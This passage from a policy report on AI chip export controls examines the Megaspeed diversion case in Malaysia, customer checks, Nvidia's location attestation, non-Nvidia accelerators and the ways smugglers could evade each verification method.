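YTL Power denied that its data centers had helped transfer Nvidia chips to Chinese customers, calling the reports "speculative and unsubstantiated" and "completely untrue" (The Star, *YTL Power denies links to Nvidia controversy*, 2026). It also said its services comply with Malaysian law and US trade controls (Malaysiakini, *YTL Power denies Johor data centre facilitated Nvidia chip transfers to China*, 2026). In general, a colocation tenant can serve a Chinese customer remotely without transferring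 any chips and without its landlord knowing.

On November 23, 2026, BIS moved to add Megaspeed, Speedmatrix, Swiftdata, Apex and three related companies to the Entity List. Suppliers now need a license to send them anything the export regulations cover, and BIS will deny applications by default. BIS cited a "significant risk" that the companies were or would become involved in diverting advanced computing goods. The blog Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026) notes that the rule doesn't state that a diversion occurred.

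Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, questioned whether the listing would stop AI chip sales to Megaspeed. BIS had left out a footnote that often clarifies that a listing covers foreign-made goods containing US technology, according to *US blacklists Megaspeed, targeting firm central to Nvidia crisis* (2026). BIS replied that exporting advanced chips to Megaspeed is now unlawful wherever the chips are made. A Commerce official said the footnote was unnecessary because existing rules cover all AI chips shipped abroad.

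Megaspeed has denied wrongdoing and said Alice Huang left in August 2025. Alibaba called Apex's listing "erroneous" and promised to challenge it. Alibaba also said that Apex had never diverted restricted chips. This could be true even if Alibaba used the chips in Johor, because using chips remotely was usually legal at the time and didn't require moving them.

Malaysia's investment agency said it would advise all data center operators not to host the seven companies, lease them space or provide them with services. This goes further than the US listing, which restricts supplying them with goods, software and technology but doesn't obviously stop a landlord from leasing them space. The trade ministry noted that one company listed under Malaysia, PT Megaspeed International, is Megaspeed's Indonesian subsidiary, so a compliance department that checked only the Indonesian entries could miss it.

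DayOne, a landlord that rented 18 megawatts of capacity to Speedmatrix, told its lenders that it would end the relationship within 90 days, according to *DayOne Cuts Ties With Megaspeed's Malaysian Unit as Nvidia Chip Fallout Widens* (Faisal, 2026). Malaysiakini's *Data centre giant cuts ties with Megaspeed's M'sian unit amid Nvidia controversy* (2026) also links DayOne's decision to the listing.

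### What a location check would have found in Johor

If Speedmatrix was running the chips in Johor for Alibaba, the chips would have passed a location check. A landmark in Singapore would have received quick replies from them, correctly showing that they were nearby. An inspector with a list of serial numbers would also have found them.

A customer check would have found more, because Apex openly belongs to Alibaba and whoever signed a contract with it could have identified its ultimate parent in minutes. But the companies that knew about the customer generally had no duty to tell the US government. Someone who checked only Speedmatrix's immediate customer could also have missed Apex because of the cloud agreements between Megaspeed's own companies.

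Location checks would have helped more with the separate allegation that Megaspeed smuggled chips into China. Nvidia at first couldn't find roughly 50,000 of the chips, and regular pings could have shown how many of those were still in Southeast Asia.

Malaysian officials visited data centers that Speedmatrix used, but the trade ministry said the visits were routine and did not clear the company. The ministry also described Speedmatrix as a tenant that brings its own servers and chips into the country (Tan, 2026, *Malaysia denies clearing Megaspeed, checks for illegal chip re-exports*). Malaysia doesn't require a permit to import AI chips, but since July 2025 it has required one to send high-performance US chips out of the country.

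Free Malaysia Today's *Nvidia's Blackwell tech used at China site tied to Alice Huang* (2026) describes a contrasting case, in which two Chinese companies reportedly installed Nvidia's Blackwell chips in a Shanghai data center linked to Alice Huang. Chips in Shanghai would be too far from Singapore to respond to a landmark there quickly enough to pass a strict location check, no matter who had sold them.

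Location checks would also be useful as Speedmatrix leaves its landlords' buildings. DayOne's 18 megawatts could power about 9,000 chips, and Speedmatrix will have to move any servers it has there. A customer check can't show whether those servers go to another building in Johor or to a port.

### Passing the duty down the chain

One remedy is to require each company in the chain to impose the same duties on the next. BIS's unfinished 2024 proposal would have done this for foreign resellers of American cloud services. In the Johor example, the data center would require the Bangkok firm to identify its customers and their ultimate parents, keep records of them and put the same terms in its own contracts. The Singapore agency would then have to identify the Shenzhen company before giving it access.

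It is harder to decide who should hold the customers' names. If every company passes its customers' names up the chain, the data center learns who is using its chips, but the Bangkok firm has to give its customer list to a supplier that might prefer to deal with those customers directly. If each company keeps its own records, investigators have to get the Bangkok firm's name from the data center, then the agency's name in Thailand, and then the user's name in Singapore, and the agency might have closed by the time they reach it. An independent auditor or regulator could hold the full list and tell suppliers only whether the final user was allowed.

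A dishonest reseller can break any promise it signs, and suing a shell company may recover nothing. The data center's best leverage is its control over the machines. The data center can forbid resale without its consent and cut off a customer that won't identify a new user. It can also watch for signs of resale, such as a sudden change in login addresses or in the kind of work the chips are doing.

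The remote-access rule already covers some resale. It applies to computing power that a data center provides directly or indirectly, and Morrison Foerster describes it as covering power provided "to or for" companies with a Chinese parent. In the example, the data center provides power to the Bangkok firm for the Shenzhen company, so the rule still applies despite the two companies in between.

Resale may leave the data center without the "knowledge" that triggers the license requirement. The rule requires robust due diligence, but how far a data center must look beyond its own customer probably depends on the warning signs. A Bangkok firm with 12 employees and no AI product that rents 1,000 H100s will almost certainly resell the computing power, so the data center should ask who the buyers are. The data center would have less reason to ask a large Thai bank with its own AI department.

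The agency's position is less clear. It knows who the user is but never possesses the chips, and reselling access to them may not count as an export, reexport or transfer. BIS could accuse the agency of helping someone else break the export rules, but that would be harder if the data center didn't know enough to have broken those rules.

Checking names against the Entity List helps only until the people involved use a new company. *Entity List Additions Cool to Their Slowest Pace Since 2008* (2026), from the Washington think tank CSIS, explains that procurement networks keep switching to new intermediaries, so a list that stops growing covers fewer of the relevant companies.

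### Adding up what one customer rents

Even if every provider answers honestly, a customer that splits its rentals among unconnected data centers can stay below the threshold at each one. Someone would have to combine the records to see the total.

Marketplaces make customer checks harder. A customer could rent one eight-chip server from each of 100 hosts and get 800 H100s, slightly more than the threshold. A host with one server couldn't reasonably know about the other 99. The marketplace would know, but it owns none of the chips, and it isn't clear that 100 separate hosts count as linked data centers because one customer uses them all. A simple fix would be to require marketplaces to add up each account's use and identify the ultimate parent of any customer above a set amount. Customers could still open several accounts, so the marketplace would also have to look for shared payment details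 and similar software.

Auditors could compare a provider's purchases, customer contracts and payments. For example, an auditor who saw an order for 2,248 servers and a contract for 2,248 modules in Megaspeed's records would know which customer to ask about. Auditors would also need access to the records of affiliated companies, or they might see only one Megaspeed company buying from another.

### Nvidia's demand for customer lists

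Nvidia may be able to do some customer checks without a new law. The Information reported in November 2026 that Nvidia now requires neoclouds to list their customers and the capacity each one needs before allocating them any chips. Nvidia hasn't published the requirement and declined to comment, according to *Nvidia Now Demands Customer Lists From Neoclouds Before Handing Over GPUs* (Faisal, 2026).

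Having Nvidia demand customer lists from neoclouds has two advantages over asking each provider to police itself. First, while chips are scarce, neoclouds that refuse may get none, which would seriously threaten their business. Second, Nvidia could notice a customer that appeared on several neoclouds' lists, which no single neocloud can do.

But a list of direct customers wouldn't show resale. If a neocloud listed the Bangkok firm, Nvidia would see a Thai customer and might count its 1,000 chips toward the neocloud's non-Chinese business. That miscount would weaken Nvidia's policy of not selling to companies that rent more than half their capacity to Chinese firms. To be more useful, the list would have to name the final users and identify which customers are resellers. The neocloud would also have to update it, because customers can sign up after the chips arrive.

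Nvidia's interests also differ from the government's, since strict enforcement would reduce its revenue. The investment bank Jefferies estimates that the remote-access rule could cost the company $44 billion to $62 billion in data-center revenue next year. Customer lists would also give Nvidia valuable commercial information about its customers' customers, even if it didn't use them to enforce export controls. BIS or an independent auditor could check a sample of the lists and limit what Nvidia does with the information.

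Faisal, citing the Financial Times, reports that Nvidia has told its manufacturers to pause AI server shipments to four Southeast Asian countries, including Malaysia and Singapore, until it decides how to follow the remote-access rule. The pause stops both good and bad customers there from getting new chips, and it doesn't affect chips that are already installed.

### Could scattered chips train a frontier model?

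For now, the large deals between Chinese companies and neoclouds are a bigger concern for frontier training than marketplaces of small hosts. ByteDance's deployment with Aolani involved about 36,000 B200s, and Speedmatrix's GB300 order would have supplied nearly 18,000 chips. GB300 chips come in racks of 72, with very fast connections among all the chips in a rack. A customer who assembled the same number of chips from small hosts would get a mixture of chip models in different buildings, connected by the ordinary internet.

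For the 100-billion-parameter model described earlier, each exchange of updates during training is about 200 gigabytes. That takes four seconds over a 400-gigabit link of the kind AI data centers use, but nearly 27 minutes over a good 1-gigabit internet connection. In an ordinary training run, which may need hundreds of thousands of exchanges, chips linked by that internet connection would be idle almost all the time.

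Researchers can reduce the waiting by compressing updates and exchanging them less often. In 2024, the company Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-1, a model with 10 billion parameters, using up to 112 H100s on three continents. Training took about 6 × 10<sup>22</sup> operations, by the usual estimate of six operations per parameter for each of its trillion tokens (pieces of text). That is less than a thousandth of Biden's reporting threshold of 10<sup>26</sup>. The experiment shows that scattered training works, but it is two years old and the methods are improving, so it doesn't show how large such training can get.

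Running a finished model is much easier, because a single server with eight H100s has 640 gigabytes of memory, more than enough for the 200-gigabyte model. The main risk for the customer is that a host might copy the model. This doesn't matter if the developer has already published it, as many Chinese developers have.

Training and running models are also less distinct than they used to be. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many problems and learns from the results. Generating the attempts often takes much of the computing, and scattered machines can do it while one well-connected cluster updates the model.

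Neoclouds fall between the small hosts and the huge deals, with hundreds or thousands of well-connected chips each. Their number could grow, because thousands of B300s that companies bought for Chinese renters have reached the resale market since BIS announced the rule. Suppose a Chinese company used resellers to rent 333 B200s, just under the threshold, from each of 20 unconnected providers. If its training method could tolerate the slow links between providers, the 6,660 chips could perform about 4 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations in 90 days at a third of their top speed, hundreds of times as many as INTELLECT-1 used. Investigators would need records from several of the providers or resellers to show that one company had rented all the chips.

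## Do chip mechanisms reach accelerators that Nvidia does not make?

Almost all the smuggled and rented chips described so far came from Nvidia, but other designers' chips supply about a third of the world's AI computing power. Nvidia can't add a location check or a license to a chip that Google or Huawei designed. Each designer would have to build its own mechanism and would hold the keys used to authenticate its chips' responses.

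Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence service depends heavily on the chip's designer. As Nvidia describes it, a small program on the server sends the GPU's attestation to Nvidia's verification service. That service compares the attestation with reference values that Nvidia produces when it builds the firmware, and returns a pass or a fail. AMD would have to supply all of this for its own chips, although the same landmark servers could time replies from any make of chip.

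A regulator may not know which company to ask about a custom chip. Google designs its TPUs, but Epoch AI reports that Broadcom, another American chip company, does the physical design and places the orders with TSMC. The regulator would have to find out which of them installs the keys.

### How much computing power each group supplies

Epoch AI has estimated sales of AI chips by model and quarter since 2022. The table adds up those estimates through about October 2025, measured in H100-equivalents. Amazon's total is lower than in the original data because Amazon later disclosed that it had 1.4 million Trainium2 chips, far fewer than Epoch AI had assumed.

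| Chips | Share of computing power sold since 2022 | Share sold in July–September 2025 | Public attestation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia Blackwell | 37% | 60% | Yes, including through Fleet Intelligence |
| Older Nvidia chips | 29% | 3% | For the Hopper generation, but not through Fleet Intelligence |
| Google, Amazon and AMD | 30% | 33% | No service comparable to Nvidia's is established |
| Huawei and Cambricon | 4% | 4% | None that US authorities could rely on |

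Google accounts for well over half of the 30% in the third row. These figures are rough. For example, Nvidia has said it shipped 3 million Blackwell chips by October 2025, while Epoch AI's model gives about 2.5 million, so Blackwell's share may be too low. The estimates also leave out Microsoft's Maia chips, Meta's MTIA chips, Intel's accelerators and those of several start-ups. Epoch AI thinks the chips it doesn't track probably add up to less than 10% of the world's AI computing power.

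The mix of chips has changed quickly since then. Epoch AI expects Nvidia to sell 5.9 million chips in 2026, with the computing power of 23 million H100s. That is more computing power than all the tracked designers had sold by the end of 2025. Most of these chips are Blackwell chips or their successor, Rubin, and both can attest through Fleet Intelligence. The older Nvidia chips' share of the world's computing power will therefore probably fall to around a tenth by the end of 2026.

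Broadcom shipped about 800,000 of Google's TPUs in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. Their combined computing power equals that of 2 million H100s and is twice what Broadcom shipped the quarter before. That is about a third of what Nvidia sells in an average quarter. Newer Nvidia chips are making attestation more common, but a system that covered only Nvidia would still miss a large part of the new supply.

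### Older Nvidia chips

Fleet Intelligence can monitor the health of Hopper chips, such as the H100 and H200, but it offers attestation only for Blackwell and Rubin. Nvidia's *Blackwell Single GPU Attestation Example*, a guide for programmers using its confidential-computing tools, gives the same steps for attesting a single Hopper GPU as for a Blackwell, so the limit doesn't seem to come from Hopper chips lacking the key needed for attestation. Nvidia's announcement of Fleet Intelligence doesn't explain the difference.

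Hopper chips provide more than 90% of the computing power in the "older Nvidia chips" row. If Nvidia extended the service's attestation to them, the service could cover about 64% of computing power, up from 37%, based on sales through October 2025. The remaining older chips are mostly A100s and a version of them for the Chinese market, which provide only about 2% of the world total.

These older chips still matter for frontier AI. In December 2025, the Institute for Progress found that 18 of the 20 most powerful publicly documented GPU clusters mainly used Hopper chips. It also noted that developers had kept using earlier generations to train frontier models for about four years.

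A chip that can attest also doesn't help until its owner enrolls it. Nvidia says Fleet Intelligence covers more than 100,000 GPUs, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). That is about 2% of the roughly 4.5 million AI chips Nvidia sold in 2025. Coverage should grow now that Nvidia is requiring neoclouds outside the US to use the service, but the company hasn't said when the requirement starts, which chip models it covers, or what will happen to a neocloud that refuses.

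The requirement is also Nvidia's own policy and doesn't bind its competitors. A neocloud in Johor that didn't want to run Fleet Intelligence could try to buy AMD chips instead. The Chip Security Act could close that gap, because it covers exported chips from every designer.

### Custom chips in their designers' own data centers

Location checks would add much less for most TPUs and Trainium chips because their designers already know where they are. These chips have usually stayed in data centers that the designers run or rent. Epoch AI estimates that at the end of 2025 Google owned the equivalent of about 5 million H100s, almost 4 million of which came from TPUs.

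Amazon is an even clearer example. Epoch AI estimates that about a million Trainium2 chips, most of Amazon's total, were running at two sites in Indiana and Mississippi at the end of 2025. It could follow the construction of those sites in satellite images. A ping would confirm that the chips were in Indiana, but it wouldn't show that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, was renting them, which Amazon knows from its contracts.

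In these cases, a check by the chip's designer would also give a government weak evidence. If Google made the chips, held the keys, ran the data center and reported the results, officials would be relying on Google's word at every step. An outside auditor who counted chips and read customer contracts would give them information that depends less on Google.

Customer checks wouldn't help with Meta's chips, because Meta mainly uses its computing power itself. Meta said in March 2026 that it had deployed "hundreds of thousands" of MTIA chips, although Epoch AI thinks most are older models with a small fraction of an H100's power. Microsoft has published little about how many Maia chips it uses.

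Companies that design custom chips are also starting to sell them to other companies. In 2025, SemiAnalysis reported that Google would sell TPU systems to outside companies. Anthropic wanted at least 1 million TPUs, some bought and some rented, and SemiAnalysis named Meta as another large customer. By September 2026, Broadcom was delivering Google's Ironwood TPUs for Anthropic, according to Constellation Research's *Broadcom reports strong Q3, sees AI chip revenue accelerating in Q4*. CRN's *Broadcom Q3 Results* adds that investment firms had provided the first $35 billion of financing for a 1-gigawatt deployment, and that Broadcom had begun shipping OpenAI's first custom chip.

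Once another company owns a TPU, Google's building records no longer show where it is. The risk of smuggling is small while the known buyers are large American AI companies, which have little reason to smuggle chips they badly need. The risk would be larger if Google or Broadcom began selling TPUs to small neoclouds in Southeast Asia, and a location check would then be about as useful on a TPU as on an Nvidia Blackwell chip.

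AMD already sells finished accelerators to other companies. Epoch AI attributes most of those sales to Meta and Microsoft, based mainly on estimates from 2024, but anyone who can get an export license, or doesn't need one, can buy the rest. Leaving Nvidia aside, a chip mechanism would therefore probably add more at AMD than at any other American designer. AMD's chips may already contain keys for their own security features, but regulators would still need AMD to let outsiders use them.

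### Why US law can bind AMD but not Huawei

AMD, Google and Amazon have their headquarters and many of their engineers in the United States. Their most powerful chips fall under US export rules even when TSMC makes them in Taiwan. The US government could make a location mechanism a condition of exporting the chips, and a company that ignored the condition would risk fines and lost foreign sales. The condition wouldn't apply to Amazon's Trainium chips in Indiana, which aren't exports.

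The US has no similar leverage over Huawei, whose Ascend chips are the leading Chinese accelerators, or over its smaller competitor Cambricon. Huawei is already under strict US trade restrictions, so the threat of losing American business would have little effect. Its engineers and signing keys are in China. The Chinese government, which summoned Nvidia over suspected tracking, is unlikely to let Huawei report the location of its chips to Washington.

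Even if Huawei agreed, US officials would have little reason to trust the results, because an attestation is only as trustworthy as the company that controls the keys. Huawei could certify an ordinary computer in Singapore as an Ascend chip, and that computer could answer every ping on time.

In May 2025, BIS warned that using Huawei's Ascend chips anywhere in the world could violate US export rules, on the grounds that Huawei had probably used American technology to make them. The warning may discourage a company in Malaysia from buying Ascend chips, but it doesn't add a location check to the chips.

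### Foundries and packagers

The US has more influence over the factories that foreign designers depend on. A teardown cited by Epoch AI found that Huawei's best chip of 2025, the Ascend 910C, contained processor dies from TSMC and memory from the South Korean companies Samsung and SK Hynix. A *die* is the bare piece of silicon that does the computing. A packaging company joins it to memory and seals both into a finished chip.

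Foundries and packagers can't always tell what a customer will do with a chip, and a Chinese AI company could order through another firm. The Foundry Due Diligence Rule, an earlier BIS regulation, therefore requires factories to presume that certain advanced processors are restricted AI chips for data centers, unless BIS has approved or authorized the designer. The factory must then either get a license wherever a restricted AI chip would need one or show in an accepted way that the presumption is wrong.

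The remote-access rule of November 2026 reduces the number of accepted ways. According to Morrison Foerster, the remaining ones depend on where the designer is located or where its ultimate parent is headquartered. BIS says the change affects designers in places that need a license for advanced AI chips. Its stated aim is to oversee companies from certain countries that use advanced factories in third countries.

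Suppose a design firm in Malaysia, with a parent in Shenzhen, asks a Taiwanese foundry to make what it calls a network processor. The foundry now has fewer ways to accept that description without applying for a license. It must also perform due diligence on the firm, including checking for Chinese owners. Unlike checks on finished chips, this customer verification by the foundry can stop a chip from being made.

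The rule doesn't require foundries to add keys or location features to the chips they make. A future rule could require them for foreign designs, but if the US didn't trust the designer, someone else would have to control the keys. The provisions also do little about dies that SMIC, China's leading foundry, makes for Huawei. Epoch AI expects Huawei's newest chips to depend much more on SMIC than the 910C did.

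### Would tracking drive buyers to Chinese chips?

One objection to all these mechanisms is that customers who don't want an American tracking system in their servers will buy Chinese chips instead. The US would then have less information than before, because it can't check Huawei's chips. The Institute for Security and Technology warns that tighter customer checks and monitoring can give another country a counterintelligence reason to rely on its own computing power. It argues that each new layer of monitoring could shorten the time American companies have influence over China's AI industry.

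Companies in China are already switching from Nvidia to Chinese chips. Tom's Hardware reports that Nvidia told investors it was "effectively foreclosed" from the Chinese data-center market, and that Huawei expects about $12 billion in AI chip revenue this year. In April 2026, the research firm DIGITIMES projected that Chinese vendors would ship 2.12 million high-end accelerators that year, more than twice as many as in 2025.

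But this shift happened without a US location mandate. American restrictions kept Nvidia's best chips out of China, and Beijing wanted Chinese companies to buy domestic ones. The Institute for Security and Technology cites reports that Chinese officials tied some approvals of foreign chips to minimum purchases of Chinese alternatives and cautioned companies against buying foreign chips unless strictly necessary. A tracking requirement would give Beijing another argument for this policy.

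The stronger reply is that Huawei can't make enough chips to replace Nvidia's. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce 1.5 million chips in 2026, with the computing power of about 880,000 H100s, or less than 4% of what Nvidia will sell. DIGITIMES gives Chinese vendors a larger share, about 13% of the world market, but it counts chips rather than computing power, and a typical Huawei chip is much less powerful than a typical Nvidia one.

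High-bandwidth memory, the fast memory stacked beside the processor, is the main limit on Huawei's output. If Huawei could use only Chinese-made memory, its output could stay at around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028. Epoch AI estimates that it would reach only about 11% of Nvidia's even if Huawei smuggled in ten times as much usable memory as China could supply that year.

The Council on Foreign Relations goes further, arguing that even a hundredfold increase in production by 2027 wouldn't bring Huawei to half of Nvidia's output. That claim is hard to reconcile with Epoch AI's figures, since a hundred times Huawei's 880,000 would be almost four times what Nvidia is selling this year. Even if the claim is wrong, Huawei is far behind, and China's own demand for computing power is growing.

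This leaves few Chinese chips for customers elsewhere. Epoch AI (2026) assigns all of Huawei's Ascend chips to Chinese customers because it found no evidence of significant sales abroad. Even if Huawei exported its entire 2026 output, it would supply only about ten deployments with as much computing power as ByteDance's in Malaysia. For now, a data center operator in Johor who wants to avoid Nvidia's checks would find it easier to switch to another American designer than to a Chinese one.

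The objection is more persuasive for running AI models than for training them. Tom's Hardware reports that Chinese companies still seek Nvidia chips for training but have competitive domestic options for running models. Running models often depends more on how fast a chip reads its memory than on how fast it calculates. Epoch AI assumes that Huawei's Ascend 950DT sells for about $20,000 and Nvidia's B300 for $40,000. At those prices, the two chips offer equal memory speed per dollar, but the B300 offers more than three times as much calculation per dollar.

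A monitoring mandate that costs American companies few foreign sales in 2027 could cost them more by 2030. Epoch AI projects that Nvidia will have 73 times as much usable high-bandwidth memory as Huawei in 2026, but 11 times as much in 2028. Nvidia's chips should get more computing out of each gigabyte over that period, so Huawei wouldn't catch up. But it might have enough chips to offer some to countries that object to American monitoring.

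### Customer checks work with any make of chip

A compute provider doesn't need a chip designer's help to find out who its customer is. It could ask the Kuala Lumpur start-up for the same documents about its owners whether the start-up rented H100s, TPUs or Ascend chips. Providers can also check customers who rent chips that are already installed, including A100s that may never get a location feature.

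The remote-access rule's threshold also works for chips from other designers, because it is based on processing power rather than the number of Nvidia chips. An Ironwood TPU is about 2.3 times as powerful as an H100 by Epoch AI's conversion, so a foreign data center could provide covered Chinese customers with about 325 Ironwood TPUs without exceeding the threshold. The limit for AMD's MI300X would be about 570.

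But someone has to be able to make the provider do the checks. The threat of losing American supplies would matter much less to a Malaysian neocloud that used only Huawei chips than to one that used Nvidia's or AMD's. Malaysia could still require the checks under its own laws, whatever chips the neocloud used.

In ChinaTalk, Zakaria argues that the US needs a customer-verification scheme to know how China uses computing power. But cloud companies in China answer to the Chinese government, so even a scheme that covered every provider outside China would miss the chips in China, including Huawei's.

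## How hard is each method to deceive?

Customer checks work with any make of chip, but someone with convincing documents may pass one. Faking a chip's location takes physical access to the chip and rare technical skill, but an owner can avoid the check by unplugging the network cable. The table compares what someone would need to deceive each method.

| Method | Way to cheat | What the cheat needs | Does the effort grow with the number of chips? |
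|---|---|---|---|
| Location check | Give no reply | Nothing | No, but every silent chip is a lead |
| Location check | Send a false reply from a permitted site | The chip and a specialized laboratory, or an insider at the manufacturer | Usually |
| On-site inspection | Show replicas | Money, a warehouse and helpers | Yes |
| On-chip licensing | Get licenses under a false name | False papers or a front company | Hardly |
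| On-chip licensing | Disable the lock | The chip and a specialized laboratory, or a software flaw | Not if one flaw affects every chip |
| Customer verification | Rent through a front company | Company papers and a hired director | Hardly |
| Customer verification | Have the provider's staff look away | An insider | Hardly |

### Who would cheat?

Brass and Aarne sort chip owners who might cheat by how much they would spend and how much they fear discovery. "Minimally adversarial" owners, such as American tech companies, would spend little and strongly want to avoid getting caught. "Covertly adversarial" owners, such as international shell companies, would spend a lot but still want to stay hidden. "Openly adversarial" owners, such as rogue states and their intelligence agencies, would spend even more and don't care about getting caught.

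Smugglers don't fully fit any of these groups. A shell company set up to import one shipment of servers expects to disappear within months, so it has little to fear from being discovered after that, but it probably doesn't have a laboratory as an intelligence agency does.

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* sorts attackers by skill. Commercial companies would mostly look for flaws in software. Well-funded criminal groups could also attack selected chips physically, and states could take chips apart in specialized laboratories. Even for a state, though, doing this to thousands of chips one at a time is economically implausible, according to the survey. A laboratory that needed a day for each chip would take about 27 years to get through 10,000. A software flaw is more dangerous at this scale because the same attack may work on every chip of that model.

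### False replies from a permitted site

A smuggler with a chip in Shenzhen could try to get around the looser distance limits with a private fiber line or satellite link. According to the later IAPS plan, such a link takes money and expertise, and the messages' route could still reveal it. The smuggler could also try hacking a landmark, but the system can use enough landmarks that a few false measurements don't change the result.

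Copying the chip's secret key would be more useful to a smuggler, because an ordinary computer in Singapore could then sign every challenge on time while the chip ran in Shenzhen. This would be worse for investigators than getting no reply, because they would wrongly rule the chip out. Researchers at Purdue University and Georgia Tech have shown that someone with physical access to a server can extract keys and use them to undermine Nvidia's confidential computing, according to SecurityWeek. Intel (2025) says its own secure hardware isn't meant to stop physical attacks of this kind.

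Each chip has its own key, so a smuggler with 1,000 chips would normally need to copy 1,000 keys. But someone who stole the manufacturer's key for issuing certificates, perhaps with an employee's help, could create false identities for any number of chips.

A copied key wouldn't fool an inspector who asked to see the GPU do some work. The dummy servers in the Super Micro case might have looked right to a visitor, but they couldn't have signed a challenge. According to CFO Dive, prosecutors say the defendants staged thousands of them for the manufacturer's compliance team. NonPro Archive's *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026) adds that they prepared some for a Commerce Department inspection in December 2025. To pass both an inspection and a location check, the defendants would have needed a copied key for every missing chip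 and a working GPU wherever the inspector chose to look.

### Why silence is a lead

Most smugglers wouldn't bother with such deception, because they could keep the chip from contacting a landmark and it would still work. But with a registry of chips and buyers, investigators would know whom to ask about a chip that wasn't reporting. Brass and Aarne suggest investigating chips that have never reported a location as well as those that have stopped.

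Suppose a Malaysian company buys 2,000 chips and 40 of them don't reply. They may be broken or in storage, and the company can probably produce them. If 1,900 stop replying in the same week, an inspector should visit at once. The explanation could still be innocent, such as a bankruptcy or a move to an air-gapped building, but an honest company can document either one and has good reason not to leave that many expensive chips idle for long.

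A chip that doesn't reply is suspicious only if honest owners' chips normally do. Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence still covers only a small share of the company's chips, so not replying is normal. Requiring every exporter to take part would do more to expose smugglers than making replies harder to fake.

The lead may come too late to recover the chips, because the shell company that bought them may be gone. Investigators can still look into the distributor, the shipping company and the source of the money, and BIS can refuse the same people's next license application. Feldgoise told Tavenner that location verification would produce leads and make smuggling more expensive, but that nobody can know exactly how much smuggling the added cost would deter.

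### The chip on the owner's workbench

Someone who rents a chip sends it programs over a network and never touches it. The provider controls the doors, the cameras and the firmware, and can cut the renter off at any sign of trouble. An owner can take as long as necessary to tamper with the chip, ruin a few spares while practicing, and refuse a firmware update that would repair a flaw.

Nvidia designed the H100's security features for the first situation. They "do not protect the operation of the GPU itself from physical attack", according to a RAND report quoted in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) finds that most high-performance chips appear to have been designed without important security practices, such as having leading outside experts try to break them. If a security feature had a flaw, the only fix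 might be to replace millions of expensive chips.

Baker and colleagues suggest tamper-evident cameras as a partial remedy, since they would show whether anyone had opened a server. This would bring a buyer's building closer to a well-run cloud data center. But a cloud provider's building protects chips only from the provider's customers. A provider that cheats has the same physical access to its chips as any other owner.

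### Recognizing a chip by its quirks

Since someone might copy a stored key, Tee and Happel proposed identifying a GPU by physical traits that are harder to copy. No two chips leave the factory exactly alike, even if they are the same model. Software can measure some of the differences, which together form a kind of fingerprint.

Under the proposal, the manufacturer or a regulator would record fingerprints from each chip before it is sold. A landmark would later ask the chip to produce one, check it against the record, and time the reply. As with the challenges in a ping, the owner mustn't be able to reuse an old answer, so each fingerprint is generated from a different number, called a *seed*. The landmark would use each seed only once, and the owner couldn't know which was next.

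Tee and Happel's method makes the processing units inside a GPU race to add one to a shared counter. The order in which they reach it differs slightly from chip to chip. A seed determines which part of each unit is used and how long it waits. The method repeats the race many times and combines the results into one fingerprint.

The method was tested on 24 Nvidia H200s rented through Vast.ai. Each chip was measured ten times with each of two seeds, for a total of 480 runs. For each chip and seed, eight runs served as the registered record and the other two as later checks. The program matched each check to the most similar fingerprint on record and picked the right GPU 98.8% of the time (95% confidence interval 97.3% to 99.5%). Using the better match from two checks, it was right every time (interval 98.5% to 100%). A separate test with eight GPUs and 16 seeds confirmed that different seeds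 give clearly different fingerprints.

This is a good result for a first attempt, but 24 chips is a small sample. They form only 276 pairs that the program could confuse, while a million chips form about 500 billion. A regulator wouldn't have to compare every pair, because it would already know which chip was supposed to be answering. But a smuggler who owned thousands of GPUs could look for one that resembled the missing chip. Tee and Happel expect that telling more chips apart would take more measurements of each chip.

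They also haven't established that a fingerprint stays the same when a chip gets hot, loses power, travels by truck or ages. Nobody has yet seriously tried to fool the method, for example by simulating a chip well enough to predict its responses. Tee and Happel suggest developing several kinds of fingerprint so that an attacker who could fake one might still fail on another.

Timing may be the hardest problem. The experiment tested whether the program could identify a chip, not locate one. Each run took about 2.9 seconds, and a signal can travel from Singapore to Shenzhen and back in about 17 milliseconds, or 0.6% of that time. If the running time normally varied by more than 0.6%, or the owner found a way to run the program 1% faster, a chip in Shenzhen could appear to be in Singapore. Tee and Happel recognize this danger, and a practical version would need to be much faster or extremely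 consistent.

### Why a license is more tempting to break

A chip stops working when its license expires but not when it fails a location check, so breaking the license lock restores the chip's full value. At the $40,000 that Epoch AI assumes for a B300, 10,000 locked chips would be worth $400 million to someone who could unlock them, enough to pay for a very good laboratory to work on breaking the lock.

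Smugglers would want to break the lock, and so might companies that owned their chips legally, either to avoid license fees or in case the US stopped renewing their licenses for political reasons. More people would then be looking for flaws, and anyone who found one could sell it.

Petrie proposed the embedded off-switches, with their thousands of locks per chip, because the firmware design could be vulnerable to such attackers. Based on smartcard makers' experience, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* doubts that 40,000 transistors per lock leave enough room for protection against physical attacks. But even if each lock had to be twice as large, 10,000 of them would take up only 1% of an H100's transistors. The extra design work and testing would probably be a bigger obstacle than the space.

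Even with unbreakable locks, the issuer would need customer checks of its own to keep front companies from getting valid licenses.

### False papers and complicit staff

A renter can get past a customer check by using a stolen identity, setting up a front company or finding an employee of the provider who will help. None of these requires a laboratory, and the cost barely depends on the size of the order. The same front company could rent 100 chips or 10,000, although the provider should ask more questions about the larger order.

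For a large order, a stolen identity is the easiest of the three deceptions to expose, because the cloud provider can call the real company. A front company is harder to expose, and an insider at the provider can get a customer approved even if its papers are poor.

In one proven case, Cadence, an American maker of chip-design software, conspired with its Chinese subsidiary from 2015 to 2021 to supply its products to a restricted Chinese military university without the required licenses, according to the Department of Justice's *United States v. Cadence Design Systems Inc*. The paperwork named the customer as Central South CAD Center, an alias for the university. Free Malaysia Today's *Cadence to plead guilty and pay US$140mil to US for China sales* (2025) reports at least 56 exports to the alias and says some employees of the Chinese subsidiary knew who was behind it. Checking the name against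 the Entity List would not have helped, because the people handling the sales already knew more about the customer than the list contained.

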